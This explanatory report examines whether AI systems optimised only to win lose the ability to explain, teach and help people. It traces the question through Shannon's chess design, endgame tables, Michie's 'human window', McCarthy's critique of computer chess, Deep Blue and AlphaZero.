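# Do AI systems built only to win lose the ability to explain, teach and help people?

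## The claim, and how a game-playing program chooses a move

A game-playing program takes a position in a game such as chess or Go and returns a move. Mathematicians and engineers designed the first ones around 1950, and researchers have tested artificial intelligence (AI) on board games ever since. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), games suit this purpose because their rules are clear and their results give an undisputed measure of progress. A developer can judge a program by a single number, its score against opponents, and keep every change that raises it.

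Since the 1970s, some AI researchers have warned that a system selected only for its score keeps only what raises that score. If a chess program could explain its moves, that ability would win no games, so selection would not protect it. If explaining took up computing time that the program could use for deeper calculation, selection would work against it. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher and early proponent of this view, coined the term "human window" for the range of program designs whose workings a person can both understand and carry out.

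The claim concerns four capacities: explaining a choice, holding knowledge that people can learn, being useful to people as a partner or tool, and handling new tasks. On the last, the AI researcher François Chollet separates skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring new skills. A system can have one of the four capacities and lack the others. For example, a program that answers with a bare number, without explaining it, can be useful to a chess player who only wants to know whether a planned move loses. People care about these capacities because without them it is hard to supervise a system, learn from it or know when to trust it.

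### Search and evaluation

Chess engines, the programs that play chess and output moves and evaluations, still broadly follow the design that Shannon (1950) set out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. Shannon noted that a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, then working backwards to see which side can force a win. But a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. Checking a million lines per second, the machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

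The machine therefore has to stop early and estimate. Its search works through possible moves and replies up to some depth. Its evaluation function then rates each position at that depth with a number for how good it is.

Shannon's example function totals each side's score and subtracts Black's from White's. A king adds 200, a queen 9, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn (three kinds of weak pawn) subtracts 0.5, and each available legal move adds 0.1. Shannon left room for further terms. If White is a pawn up, has two isolated pawns where Black has none, and has five more legal moves, the function returns 1 − 1 + 0.5 = +0.5, half a pawn in White's favour.

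The rule that turns such numbers into a choice is minimax. Take a position in which White has two candidate moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The search generates four positions and the evaluation function scores them from White's side:

| White plays | Black replies | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1 |
| A | A2 | +2 |
| B | B1 | −1 |
| B | B2 | +5 |

Black wants the number low, so Black will answer A with A1, making A worth +1, and B with B1, making B worth −1. White wants the number high and plays A. The +5 is the largest number in the table, but it doesn't affect the choice because White can reach it only if Black makes a mistake. An engine that searches deeper does the same at every level, taking the minimum on Black's moves and the maximum on White's.

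Shannon said that an evaluation function of this kind makes sense only in quiet positions, because in the middle of an exchange of queens White is a queen ahead only until Black recaptures. Engines have to keep searching until the captures are over and evaluate the position there.

They also skip many positions. In the example, once the program has valued A at +1 and found that B1 gives −1, B can be worth at most −1, so the program doesn't need to evaluate B2. This is the alpha-beta method. In the best case, by Plaat's figures, it examines about 1,000 end positions where plain minimax would examine a million. Because the program establishes that B is worse than A without computing how much worse, it has no full comparison to show anyone. Stockfish, a free chess engine, has a setting that reports several candidate moves, each with its own evaluation. The engine's FAQ recommends leaving the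 setting at one move, because time spent on the others weakens the best move found.

### What comes out

The result of the worked example is "A, +1". To reach it, Shannon's program compares two evaluations at a time, keeping one move with its number and dropping the other, until one move remains. No step produces a statement about the position that would tell a person why A is better.

Today's engines print a little more. A sample of Stockfish's raw output in Lucidar's *How to use Stockfish in command line* shows the number of positions examined (977), a score of 28 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), the line of play the engine expects from both sides, and "bestmove e2e4". Websites and chess interfaces add labels such as "blunder" or "brilliant" based on the engine's numbers.

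Sometimes the expected line of play is enough to explain a move. Press and Golubev (2026) left forced checkmates out of their test of move explanations in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* because the mating line already explains the move. Most lines end less clearly, in a position the program scores somewhat higher than the alternative, and the player still has to work out what is good about it. Press and Golubev write that the evaluation shows which move the engine prefers but not the chess ideas behind the preference.

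How much a person can learn from an engine's score depends on how the engine calculates it. Anyone can break Shannon's sum into its terms and find the extra pawn and the two isolated ones, because each term is a piece of ordinary chess advice with a weight. A neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers called parameters, contains no such labelled terms. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, and its developers changed the unit because the scores had come to match material less closely. A score of 1.0, which used to mean an advantage of one pawn, now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

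### Learning from results alone

Shannon took the values of the pieces from chess players' maxims and roughly estimated the weights for weak pawns and legal moves himself. A program can also learn its numbers by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a higher reward, a single number the program receives as it acts. In self-play, the program learns from games against copies of itself, so it doesn't need human opponents or records of human games.

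Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combined the two in AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, written **p**, together with one number v, the result it predicts. Training starts from random parameters and runs in a loop:

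1. The program plays a game against itself. A search guided by the network chooses the moves for both sides, and for each position it yields its own move probabilities, **π**.
2. The rules of the game supply the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.
3. An optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the quantity l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

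The first term of l shrinks as the predicted result approaches the real one. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search, which are usually better because the search has looked ahead. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large. After four hours of this training, AlphaZero played better chess than the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer championship, and it later played a 100-game match against that program without losing a game.

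No term in l refers to a person who might want to follow the play, or to other games. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for chess, for Go and for shogi (Japanese chess). They used the same training method for all three games, but the network trained on chess does not play Go.

The Elo rating, which is calculated from game results, is the usual measure of playing strength. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. In the conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 0.76 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Plaat puts a beginner at around 800, a mid-level player at 1600 and a professional at 2400. Some lists rate Stockfish above 4000, but those ratings come from games between engines. Its developers consider it almost impossible to place Stockfish on the human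 scale, because a person would first have to get a handful of draws and wins against it. Since the rating depends only on results, two engines with the same results get the same rating even if a student could learn a great deal from one and nothing from the other.

### Why a score might crowd out the rest, and why it might not

The claim has a mathematical version. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine whose objective covers only some of the attributes a person values. A constraint ties the attributes together, so that at the limit more of one means less of another. Their first theorem shows that if the machine's optimisation comes to rest, every attribute missing from the objective is then at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the room this frees to raise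 an attribute in the objective, and so increase its score, which means the optimisation had not yet come to rest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content and has four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The system optimises only the first two. The total value to the designer rises at first, then levels off and falls, and the same happens if the system optimises any other pair. Optimising an incomplete objective can therefore do some good before it does harm. They note that their first theorem alone does not establish harm, and a second theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off.

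For a chess engine, the scarce resource is mostly computing time. The theorem applies to capacities that compete for this time, as reporting several candidate moves does in Stockfish. It gives no reason to expect an engine to lose a capacity that uses no scarce resource, and the model leaves out capacities that help the engine win.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) base the opposing case on capacities of that last kind. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a reward, because succeeding in a rich environment takes many abilities. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to perceive dishes, remember where they belong, and perhaps use language to find out about the next mess. Their working example is AlphaZero. Go programmers had long treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems,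 each with its own objective, and had great trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero developed all of these skills from a single reward for winning. Published replies have opposed the hypothesis, including *Scalar reward is not enough*, which discusses rewards made of several numbers instead of one.

Both camps can accept that optimisation keeps the abilities that raise the score. They disagree about how many abilities that includes, which depends more on the environment than on the principle. A kitchen robot may need language because people use the kitchen, but a chess program never has to explain its moves to its opponent, and self-play involves no people. AlphaZero's success therefore supports the hypothesis for the abilities needed to win at Go, but it is weak evidence about explanation or teaching, which the game does not require.

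### Four situations that the word "loss" covers

Someone who says a system has "lost" the ability to explain itself may be describing any of four situations. The grouping below is this report's own and is not standard in the field. It is useful because each situation calls for different evidence and a different remedy.

- Nobody built the capacity in. Shannon's design has no part that forms statements about a position, so an engine on that design has lost nothing by failing to explain. Someone who wants explanations has to add a component that produces them.
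- The designers gave the capacity up because it cost score. To show this, one needs two versions of the program, with and without the capacity, and a match between them. The difference in Elo rating is then the price of having it back.
- The system has the capacity, or the knowledge it requires, but cannot express it. A network may contain a concept, which here means a pattern in its internal activity that tracks a feature of the game, while its only outputs are moves and values. Researchers have to examine the activity itself to find out, and the remedy is some form of translation.
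- The system had the capacity and training removed it. This can happen to a language model, which may explain things well before anyone trains it further for a narrow score. Only tests before and after that training can establish the loss, and the remedy lies in changing the training.

A user who sees only the output often cannot tell which of these applies. AlphaZero's network gives no reasons for its moves because it is designed to output only move probabilities and a value. This lack of reasons does not show how much the network has learned that a person could also learn.

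## Chess endgame tables that play perfectly and cannot say why

When only a few pieces remain, a chess program can use an endgame table instead of search or an evaluation function. The table lists every position with those pieces and its result under perfect play. The program looks up the position and makes the best move, so it never makes a mistake.

In 1977 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, demonstrated such a table at a computing conference in Toronto. It had about 4 million entries and covered the ending of king and queen against king and rook. With best play the queen's side wins from all but a few special positions, and chess masters could normally count on winning it against any human opponent. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, report that Thompson invited two International Masters to play the queen's side against his program: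 Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. They could not win despite many attempts, although every position they faced was winning for their side.

The program made whichever move delayed defeat the longest. Chess players learn never to separate king and rook in this ending, since the rook needs the king's protection against the queen. The program separated them repeatedly, and each time a narrow line of play held out longer. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind these moves. Thompson could not tell them, and the program gave no explanation, because it had only looked up each move in its table.

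The story comes from Michie, who had already told it in a 1977 report, and it concerns two players at one demonstration. It shows that the masters' knowledge of the ending had gaps, but not how large the gaps were or whether practice would have closed them. Thompson never built in an ability to explain, so the table did not lose one. Researchers spent the following decades on the separate question of whether a person could learn anything from its 4 million entries.

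### Working backwards from checkmate

A table is possible because a small ending has few enough positions for a computer to list them all. Four pieces on 64 squares give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, arrangements. Most of these are reflections or rotations of one another, which makes no difference to the play when there are no pawns. A later set of tables, described in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), uses this symmetry to confine the white king to one small triangle of the board, leaving 462 ways to place the two kings. With a queen and a rook on any square, that gives 462 × 64 × 64 = 1,892,352 arrangements. Either side can be to move, which doubles the total to 3,784,704, close to the 4 million of Thompson's table.

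The program then works out the results from the end of the game towards the beginning:

1. It marks every position in which the side to move is checkmated as lost.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, recording how many moves each result takes, until a complete pass adds no new marks. The positions still unmarked are draws.

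When a capture leads to a smaller ending, such as king and queen against a lone king, the program looks up the result in the table for that ending.

In a simple example from the smaller ending, the white king is on b6, the white queen is on h7 and the black king is on a8, with White to move. Queen to b7 is checkmate, so White wins in one move. If the black king is on c8 instead, White wins in one move with queen to c7. If the black king is on b8 and it is Black's turn, the king can move only to a8 or c8. The program has already marked both resulting positions as won for White, so it marks this one as lost for Black.

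A chess teacher would say that White has trapped the king on the edge of the board. The program compares marks in its table without using the idea of an edge, and the same comparison works in positions that no teacher could describe. People cannot tell whether the finished table is correct by reading it. Michie and Hayes-Michie knew of only one way to validate such a table, which was to build another from scratch and compare the two.

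### Too little, too much, and the window between

Michie contrasts an endgame table with a program that searches every line to the end of the game. The table needs a large memory and almost no calculation, but when somebody asks why a move is best, it offers too little because it holds only the move. The search program needs little memory and a great deal of calculation. It can answer the question by printing its whole analysis, but that might run to a hundred million positions. Michie and Johnston compare the person who receives it to the operators in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They say the operators made more mistakes because alarms, meter readings and print-outs overwhelmed them.

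Both extremes fail because human memory and calculation are limited. Michie and Johnston estimate that a person can make about 18 discriminations a second and hold about seven items in short-term memory, though they allow for errors of around 50% in such figures. At that rate, a person who spent one discrimination on each position would need more than 15 hours to go through a million positions. The human window lies between the two extremes, where both the calculation and the stored information stay within human limits.

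For van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, understanding a method and carrying it out are separate tests, which they apply to four ways of programming the queen-against-rook ending:

| Method | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Table of positions and moves | No, it gives a move without a reason | Yes, by looking it up as in a telephone directory |
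| Search to the end of the game | Yes, it consists of the rules of chess | No, the lines are too long to hold in the head |
| Rules that match classes of positions to moves | Yes | Yes |
| Rules that match classes of positions to intermediate goals, with a short search for each goal | Yes | Yes |

The last method follows the way people teach endings. A chess expert divides the win into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge, and the program searches only far enough to complete the current stage. This saves a lot of computation because a search grows exponentially with its depth. If each side always has ten legal moves, a search 12 moves deep, counting both sides' moves, reaches 10¹² final positions, while three searches 4 moves deep reach a total of 3 × 10⁴. The program can also report which stage it is trying to complete, which provides the reasons Berliner and Day were asking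 for.

Michie and Johnston did not think that a friendlier display could make a program outside the window understandable. They compared this to handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, when the curvature of the earth blocks the view however good the lens is. In their view, the program itself has to store its knowledge in concepts that its users already have.

### The rolling mill and the price of transparency

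Michie used chess as a test case, but his worry was about machines that people have to supervise. His industrial example came from the steel company Hoogovens, and Van Emden and Vellino retell it from a 1977 article by Hedley Voysey in *New Scientist*. A hot-strip mill passes a slab of hot steel through successive sets of rollers, each of which makes it thinner. Each set must run faster than the one before, and a mistake in the speeds can bring an entire line to an extremely costly stop.

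Human operators had controlled the speeds at a Hoogovens mill. The company wanted better performance and had accurate mathematical models of the process, so it put the mill under computer control. The results were still unsatisfactory. Hoogovens then kept the operators on as supervisors who could override the computer if they suspected a malfunction. But the operators could not understand what the line was doing under automatic control, and they were tempted to step in when it was running as intended, more accurately than they could have run it themselves. After they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to step in when they were needed.

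This case is stronger than the chess story because the whole system's performance suffered. An accurate controller and experienced operators did badly together because the operators could not tell odd but correct behaviour from a fault. The case doesn't show that a controller built around human concepts would have done better, because nobody ran one on the same mill. Better training or a separate fault alarm might also have helped.

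Michie and Johnston saw no harm in programs with hidden workings for tasks of low or middling complexity. If a program draws up a better schedule than the project director can, the director has little reason to look inside. They wanted transparency where a problem is so hard that people and machines must work on it together, or where lives or the economy depend on the outcome. One of their examples is a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that gave no explanations. They report that doctors kept using it only because of pressure from above, even though it could save lives.

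They concluded that, for such uses, "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency". They thought this was acceptable because machines were becoming cheaper while human labor was not.

Michie and Johnston argue that people must be able to use and control the result of a computation. They also present the opposing view, which they call "technomorphic". On this view, brains and computers have very different strengths, so the best method for one will differ from the best method for the other. Anatoly Karpov, then the world chess champion, could not keep a tree of a million positions in his head, and meteorologists cannot solve partial differential equations mentally, but a programmer has no reason to copy these limitations. Michie and Johnston agree that the technomorph would be right if efficient use of the machine were the only goal.

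The reply does not refute one of the technomorph's premises, that a program fitted to human thinking performs worse. Michie had published figures two years earlier that count against this premise.

### What the rule-based program cost

Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, compared three programs for classifying positions in the ending of rook against knight. One used minimax search, one looked up the answer in a table, and the third used a decision tree that a learning program had produced from examples. A decision tree is a series of questions, here about features of the position, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

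| Program | Time (milliseconds) | Memory (thousands of words) | Time × memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax search | 7.67 | 2.1 | 16.1 |
| Look-up table | 1.12 | 67.7 | 75.8 |
| Learned decision tree | 0.96 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Memory is measured in words, the computer's units of storage. The decision tree was slightly faster than the look-up table and needed about one twenty-seventh of the memory. It needed about a fifth more memory than search but took an eighth of the time. Time multiplied by memory was nearly seven times as high for search as for the tree, and more than thirty times as high for the table. Multiplication is only one way to combine the two, but any other weighting would still favor the tree over the table, because the tree was faster and used less memory.

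On this task the rule-based form therefore used the fewest computing resources of the three, with no loss of performance. However, the figures leave out two things, one of which is human labour. A learning program of this type, such as Ross Quinlan's ID3, receives each example as a fixed list of attributes, and somebody has to decide which attributes will be useful. Six years later Michie and Hayes-Michie still described this as a job for the human expert.

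The other is the effort of reading the tree, because a decision tree's rules can be hard to follow. A chess player could learn a tree with eight questions about familiar features, but probably not one that asks a hundred questions in an order chosen to fit the statistics of the examples. Measurements of computing time and memory do not show this difference.

Van Emden and Vellino give a general argument for expecting the program that needs the least memory and processing combined to lie between pure search and a pure table. Every possible program for a task can be plotted by how much memory and processing it uses. Removing each program that another beats on one measure without losing on the other leaves a frontier, with pure search at one end and the pure table at the other.

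The frontier bends inwards, towards less computing time and less memory, because improvements at either end bring diminishing returns. A search program gets faster if it stores results it would otherwise recompute, and the first few stored results help the most. Compressing a table saves memory but adds some calculation, and the first steps save the most. A second curve shows all the computers that a given sum of money can buy, some with faster processors and some with more memory. Van Emden and Vellino argue that this curve bends the other way. As the sum grows from near zero, the two curves first touch somewhere in the middle, near the rule-based programs. They conclude that using meaningful concepts in this ending saves money.

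The argument needs an idealised market in which computers of any size are for sale. Van Emden and Vellino acknowledge that even the cheapest real computer can hold the whole queen-against-rook table, so replacing it with rules saves no money. A program in the middle of the chart may also fall outside the human window, because cost can favour a balance between memory and calculation but does not by itself favour ideas that people can use. Storing past results and compressing a table both move a program towards the middle, but neither introduces a concept that a chess player would recognise. A half-compressed table with a short search attached could be cheap and still baffle Berliner and Day.

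### Learning from a table

Even if the program doesn't supply the ideas, a person might extract them by study. John Roycroft, who edited and published *EG*, a quarterly magazine on chess endings, tried to do this with the ending of two bishops against a knight. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe him as the world's foremost endgame scholar.

The ending was a good test because the table had overturned the published theory. Thompson's computation showed that the bishops win even against a famous defensive formation for the knight's side, named after the nineteenth-century analysts Kling and Horwitz. *EG* published the result in 1983. The ending was also far larger than the one in Toronto, with over 121 million arrangements of the pieces, counting illegal ones. Michie's group suspected that it might be "ultra-complex", their term for a subject too complicated for experts to form adequate concepts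 of it unaided.

Roycroft used the table to study the ending, and the researchers later tested how well he played it. They found that he had mastered at least part of it but could not master it all. He also put some of what he learned into words by dividing a sample solution into five phases, and *EG* published detailed descriptions of how to win. This knowledge from the table was incomplete, but other players could read it, and it corrected the books.

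Roycroft's progress took a lot of expert time, and he attributed it to prolonged interaction with the table. Because he was the only student and already an expert, his result is weak evidence of what ordinary players could learn this way. The experiment does show that a person can learn from a table, contrary to the simplest reading of the Toronto story. Michie later proposed three grades of machine learning and reserved the highest for systems whose results improve human performance. Thompson's table improved Roycroft's performance somewhat, although Roycroft supplied the explanations himself.

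The next attempt went worse. Michie and Hayes-Michie chose the ending of queen against two bishops, which they considered even harder for people to understand. They sent 13 grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves, the longest possible with best play by both sides, and asked them to describe its main features. They suggested breaking it into phases, as Roycroft had done, and enclosed his five-phase example. Three replied, and all asked the researchers not to use their comments publicly.

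Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the others, but busy people ignore letters for many reasons, so the response rate is poor evidence of awe. The design also gave the grandmasters a much harder task than Roycroft, because they had one line of play to work from and he had been able to query an entire table.

Michie's group also wanted software that would find the concepts itself. They started with a deliberately easy problem, the question of whether a position with two kings and a rook is legal. CIGOL, a program by Stephen Muggleton, received examples that gave only the square of each piece. One session shows how it worked:

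1. The user entered an illegal position, with the white king on c4, the rook on h1 and the black king on d5. The position is illegal because the kings stand next to each other.
2. The user entered a second, with the white king on c5, the rook still on h1 and the black king on d6.
3. CIGOL proposed a rule: with the rook on h1, any position with the white king on the c-file and the black king on the d-file is illegal. The user rejected it, since the kings might be far apart on those files.
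4. CIGOL proposed a new relation that holds between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and asked for a name. The user typed "adjacent".

The program had found part of a concept nobody had given it, but the user recognised what the relation meant, named it and rejected the false generalisation. A version that accepted every proposal automatically usually produced a result containing incorrect rules. The problem also had only 64³ = 262,144 arrangements and a definition that fits in three lines. Two bishops against a knight has hundreds of times as many arrangements, and no one had a definition of good play to aim for.

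Matej Guid, Ivan Bratko and colleagues later obtained a strategy that people can learn for a harder ending (king, bishop and knight against a lone king), where the win is forced but awkward to carry out. In *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases*, presented in 2009, a program learns rules from examples in the table and shows a chess expert a position that its rules handle badly. The expert explains the position in ordinary chess terms, and the program must take the explanation into account in the next round of learning. This is easier for the expert than stating a complete theory of the ending, which few people can do even for skills they have mastered.

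The result is an ordered list of goals, each with the conditions for pursuing it. A short search then finds the moves that reach the current goal. This is the fourth method in van Emden and Vellino's table, with an endgame table supplying the examples. Guid and colleagues turned the goals into written instructions with diagrams. They call the process semi-automatic, and the expert makes the same kind of contribution as Roycroft and the CIGOL user did.

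A strategy of this kind may take more moves to win than following the table would. In chess a win in 40 moves scores the same as a win in 30, so the extra moves don't matter unless they run into the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Players get a method they can remember, but experts have to spend time developing it.

### Why the full game is different

All of these results come from endings that a computer has solved completely, but the full game has no such solution to start from. Van Emden and Vellino use an estimate of 10⁵⁰ legal chess positions. At ten bytes each, a table of them would fill 10⁵¹ bytes, far beyond any possible memory. A program that searched for the answer instead of looking it up would need only about 10,000 bytes, but its search would never finish. Programs for the full game therefore have to estimate the value of positions, as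 Shannon's did.

In Michie's rook-against-knight test, a program that already answers correctly can improve only by using less time or memory. A program for the full game can always use spare time to search deeper and find better moves. It loses games if its rules are slow to apply or slightly wrong in unusual positions. Its rules are also harder to check. Guid and colleagues could compare each rule with a table that gives the right answer for every position, but developers of a full-game program can only try out a general rule about, say, weak pawns and count the results.

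Van Emden and Vellino nevertheless extend their argument about resources to programs that play at grandmaster strength, which they set at an Elo rating of 2700. They imagine a tournament in which players may consult a computer. A grandmaster with a reasonable move in mind will probably not drop it just because a program displays a different one, but might if the program could give reasons. This is a good argument that a program that gives reasons would be useful, but a weaker argument that anyone will build one. The design that needs the fewest resources at 2700 may not need the fewest at 2900, and competing developers want the higher rating.

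Thompson's other chess program, Belle, played the full game. It examined several million possible future positions for each move but, according to Michie and Johnston, had little chess knowledge and no capacity for general reasoning. They estimated in 1984 that it could beat 499 out of every 500 chess players in the world. Belle's method was winning in computer chess, which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, later complained had become a sport.

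## Deep Blue, Stockfish and the effect of competition on chess programs

In the mid-1960s the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the fruit fly, or *Drosophila*, of AI. Geneticists study fruit flies because a generation takes two weeks and a bottle holds a thousand flies. Kronrod meant that chess was a similarly small problem that took few resources to study and could teach researchers things that apply to large ones. McCarthy adopted the comparison, and later, in *AI as Sport* (1997), he complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies for racing. He wrote that there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

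The article appeared a month after Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. McCarthy did not dispute the achievement, but he objected that the machine needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, and took this as a measure of how little anyone understood about intelligence. Michie worried about the people who have to use and supervise a program, while McCarthy was concerned with what researchers learn by building one, so a program could meet one man's concern without meeting the other's.

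*AI as Sport* names three methods that people use in chess and that programs will need for harder problems:

- People consider only a few promising moves in each position. Early programs also discarded moves without examining them, which programmers call forward pruning, but around 1969 the leading programmers gave it up.
- People remember why a move failed and reject it in similar positions. An early Soviet program did this too. Later programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.
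- People divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and study each part before considering how they interact. Chess programs treated the board as a whole.

To illustrate the third, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He expected that people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but that existing kinds of programs could no longer search deeply.

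He also explained that designers dropped forward pruning because programs sometimes discarded good moves and played better without it. Under competition, designers gave up this capacity while it hurt their programs' results, then brought it back once they could make it work. Stockfish and other modern engines search unpromising moves less deeply or skip them, because their developers found ways of doing so that win more games than they lose. The modern rules are mostly general shortcuts, such as spending less time on moves far down the list, and don't involve the kind of judgment that McCarthy wanted to understand.

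### Research outside the tournaments

One of McCarthy's examples of chess as a proper scientific instrument was a 1968 thesis by his student Barbara Huberman, later known as Barbara Liskov. She tried to turn the advice in chess books into a program for three endings, in which a lone king faces a king and rook, a king and two bishops, or a king, bishop and knight. She found that the books explain how to tell whether one position is better than another, but don't give a procedure for choosing moves.

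McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, described how her program used this. From the current position, it looks for a way to play that leads to a better position whatever the opponent does. It repeats this search from each new position until, after several rounds, it reaches checkmate. An evaluation function, by contrast, gives each position a number almost without regard to the others. A comparison is closer to an explanation because one position has to be better in some specific respect, such as the losing king having less room. McCarthy acknowledged that the method had been shown to work only in those three endings and did not apply to the full game.

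McCarthy also praised the work of Michie, Ivan Bratko and David Wilkins. Wilkins's program PARADISE recognised patterns in a position, used them to plan an attack, and then ran a small search to check whether the plan worked. Newborn's history of computer chess, which McCarthy was reviewing, left this research out because it wasn't aimed at tournaments.

A position from Hans Berliner's 1974 thesis shows the difference between a plan and a search. White has a pawn on f6 that threatens to become a queen, so Black's king has to stay near it. A human player sees that White's king can therefore walk around the blocked pawns and capture the black pawn on e6. Berliner argued that a program looking five half-moves ahead (a half-move is one side's move) would miss this plan and put White's king in the centre.

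In 1989 McCarthy asked competitors at the computer chess world championship to try the position. Every program solved it by searching, in 3 to 20 seconds. He was not satisfied, because the human solution needs almost no search. Black's king can guard against the pawn from any of eight squares, and it doesn't matter which of them it is on at each step, so a player can treat a very large number of move sequences as one case. If White's king started further away, the programs would have to search deeper, but a person would find the problem no harder.

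The example supports McCarthy's claim that the programs lacked a useful method. It also shows why programmers had little reason to add one. The search already found the right answer in seconds, and a tournament awards no extra points for finding it with less computation.

McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, proposed contests in which judges would set critical positions and the program that answered correctly after examining the fewest positions would win. In *AI as Sport* he suggested limiting programs to one second per move on identical machines. Both rules would have rewarded efficiency but not the ability to explain.

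### How deep search came to dominate

Shannon's 1950 paper distinguished Type A chess programs, which examine every move to a fixed depth, from Type B programs, which examine only promising moves, as people do. Shannon preferred Type B but worked out a Type A design in detail. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces how Type A programs took over the field.

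Part of his explanation is technical. Minimax was easy to program, and Microchess, a 1976 program, fit in 1,024 bytes of memory. Programmers could change the evaluation function without breaking the rest. Faster hardware also improved the program without any new ideas, although each further step of depth took more computation than the last. With 30 legal moves per position and alpha-beta at its best, one extra half-move multiplies the work by about √30, or 5.5. A machine a thousand times faster can therefore look about four half-moves further ahead in the same time.

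The other part of the explanation is social. Chess already had a notation that computers could read, a large literature, a rating system and a calendar of tournaments. Chess researchers could show steady progress in numbers, which was possible in few other branches of AI. This mattered in the 1970s, when a critical British report by James Lighthill led to funding cuts. From 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. After Chess 4.0, a program based on minimax and alpha-beta, won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B.

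McCarthy's experience fits this account. He wrote in 1989 that the tournament schedule encouraged people to plan only one to three years ahead, and that both sport and the sale of chess machines encouraged secrecy about improvements. He had once persuaded a manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency, that a student's thesis on chess tactics was worthwhile, but the manager asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support.

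Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory and drew researchers away from more general work. The first claim is open to dispute. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan agrees that a search for insight into the mind became a quest for power, but credits it with advances in several areas, from heuristic search (search guided by rules of thumb) to massively parallel computing. The second claim depends on what those researchers would have discovered otherwise, which historians cannot establish. Ensmenger also wrote that computer chess had no "second act", but six years later AlphaZero learned the game from self-play.

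His history does show that selection by score can affect a whole field as well as a single program. Programs that planned lost to programs that searched, and students, prize money and publicity went to the winners, without anyone having to decide that planning was unimportant.

### Deep Blue

Thompson's Belle was the starting point for Deep Blue. Hsu recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. The Deep Blue that beat Kasparov in 1997 used 480 custom chess chips. Murray Campbell, another member of the team, said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that it examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. It usually looked six to eight moves ahead for each side, and in some lines 20 or more.

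Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge as well as speed. Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu report in *Deep Blue* (2002) that the machine's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400 in the version that lost to Kasparov in 1996. The team set most of the features' values by hand. Grandmasters played against the machine to find its weaknesses. Campbell told Scientific American that they then sat down with the team and tried to put each weakness into words so that the engineers could correct it.

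Building Deep Blue therefore required people to state a great deal of chess knowledge. An engineer could in principle separate the resulting sum into its terms, as with Shannon's, but a reader would have had to find the few that mattered among thousands. The machine would also have had to output the terms for the millions of positions in its search.

One component of Deep Blue rated opening moves on a different basis, using a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. It calculated a bonus or penalty for a move from how often grandmasters had played it, how strong those players were, how recent the games were and how they had ended. The bonus could reach half the value of a pawn. In the second game of the 1997 match, queen to d2 received a bonus of 0.17 pawns. A person can understand that good players have done well with a move, but this doesn't explain what the move accomplishes.

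In the same game, Deep Blue could have won material by moving its queen to b6. Instead it moved a bishop to e4, a quiet move that stopped Kasparov from getting active play in return. This led to a public dispute about how to explain the move. Kasparov said that only the best players in the world could find it, and that he knew how computers played chess. He suggested that people had been choosing moves for the machine. Weeks later he praised the move as showing "a very human sense of danger".

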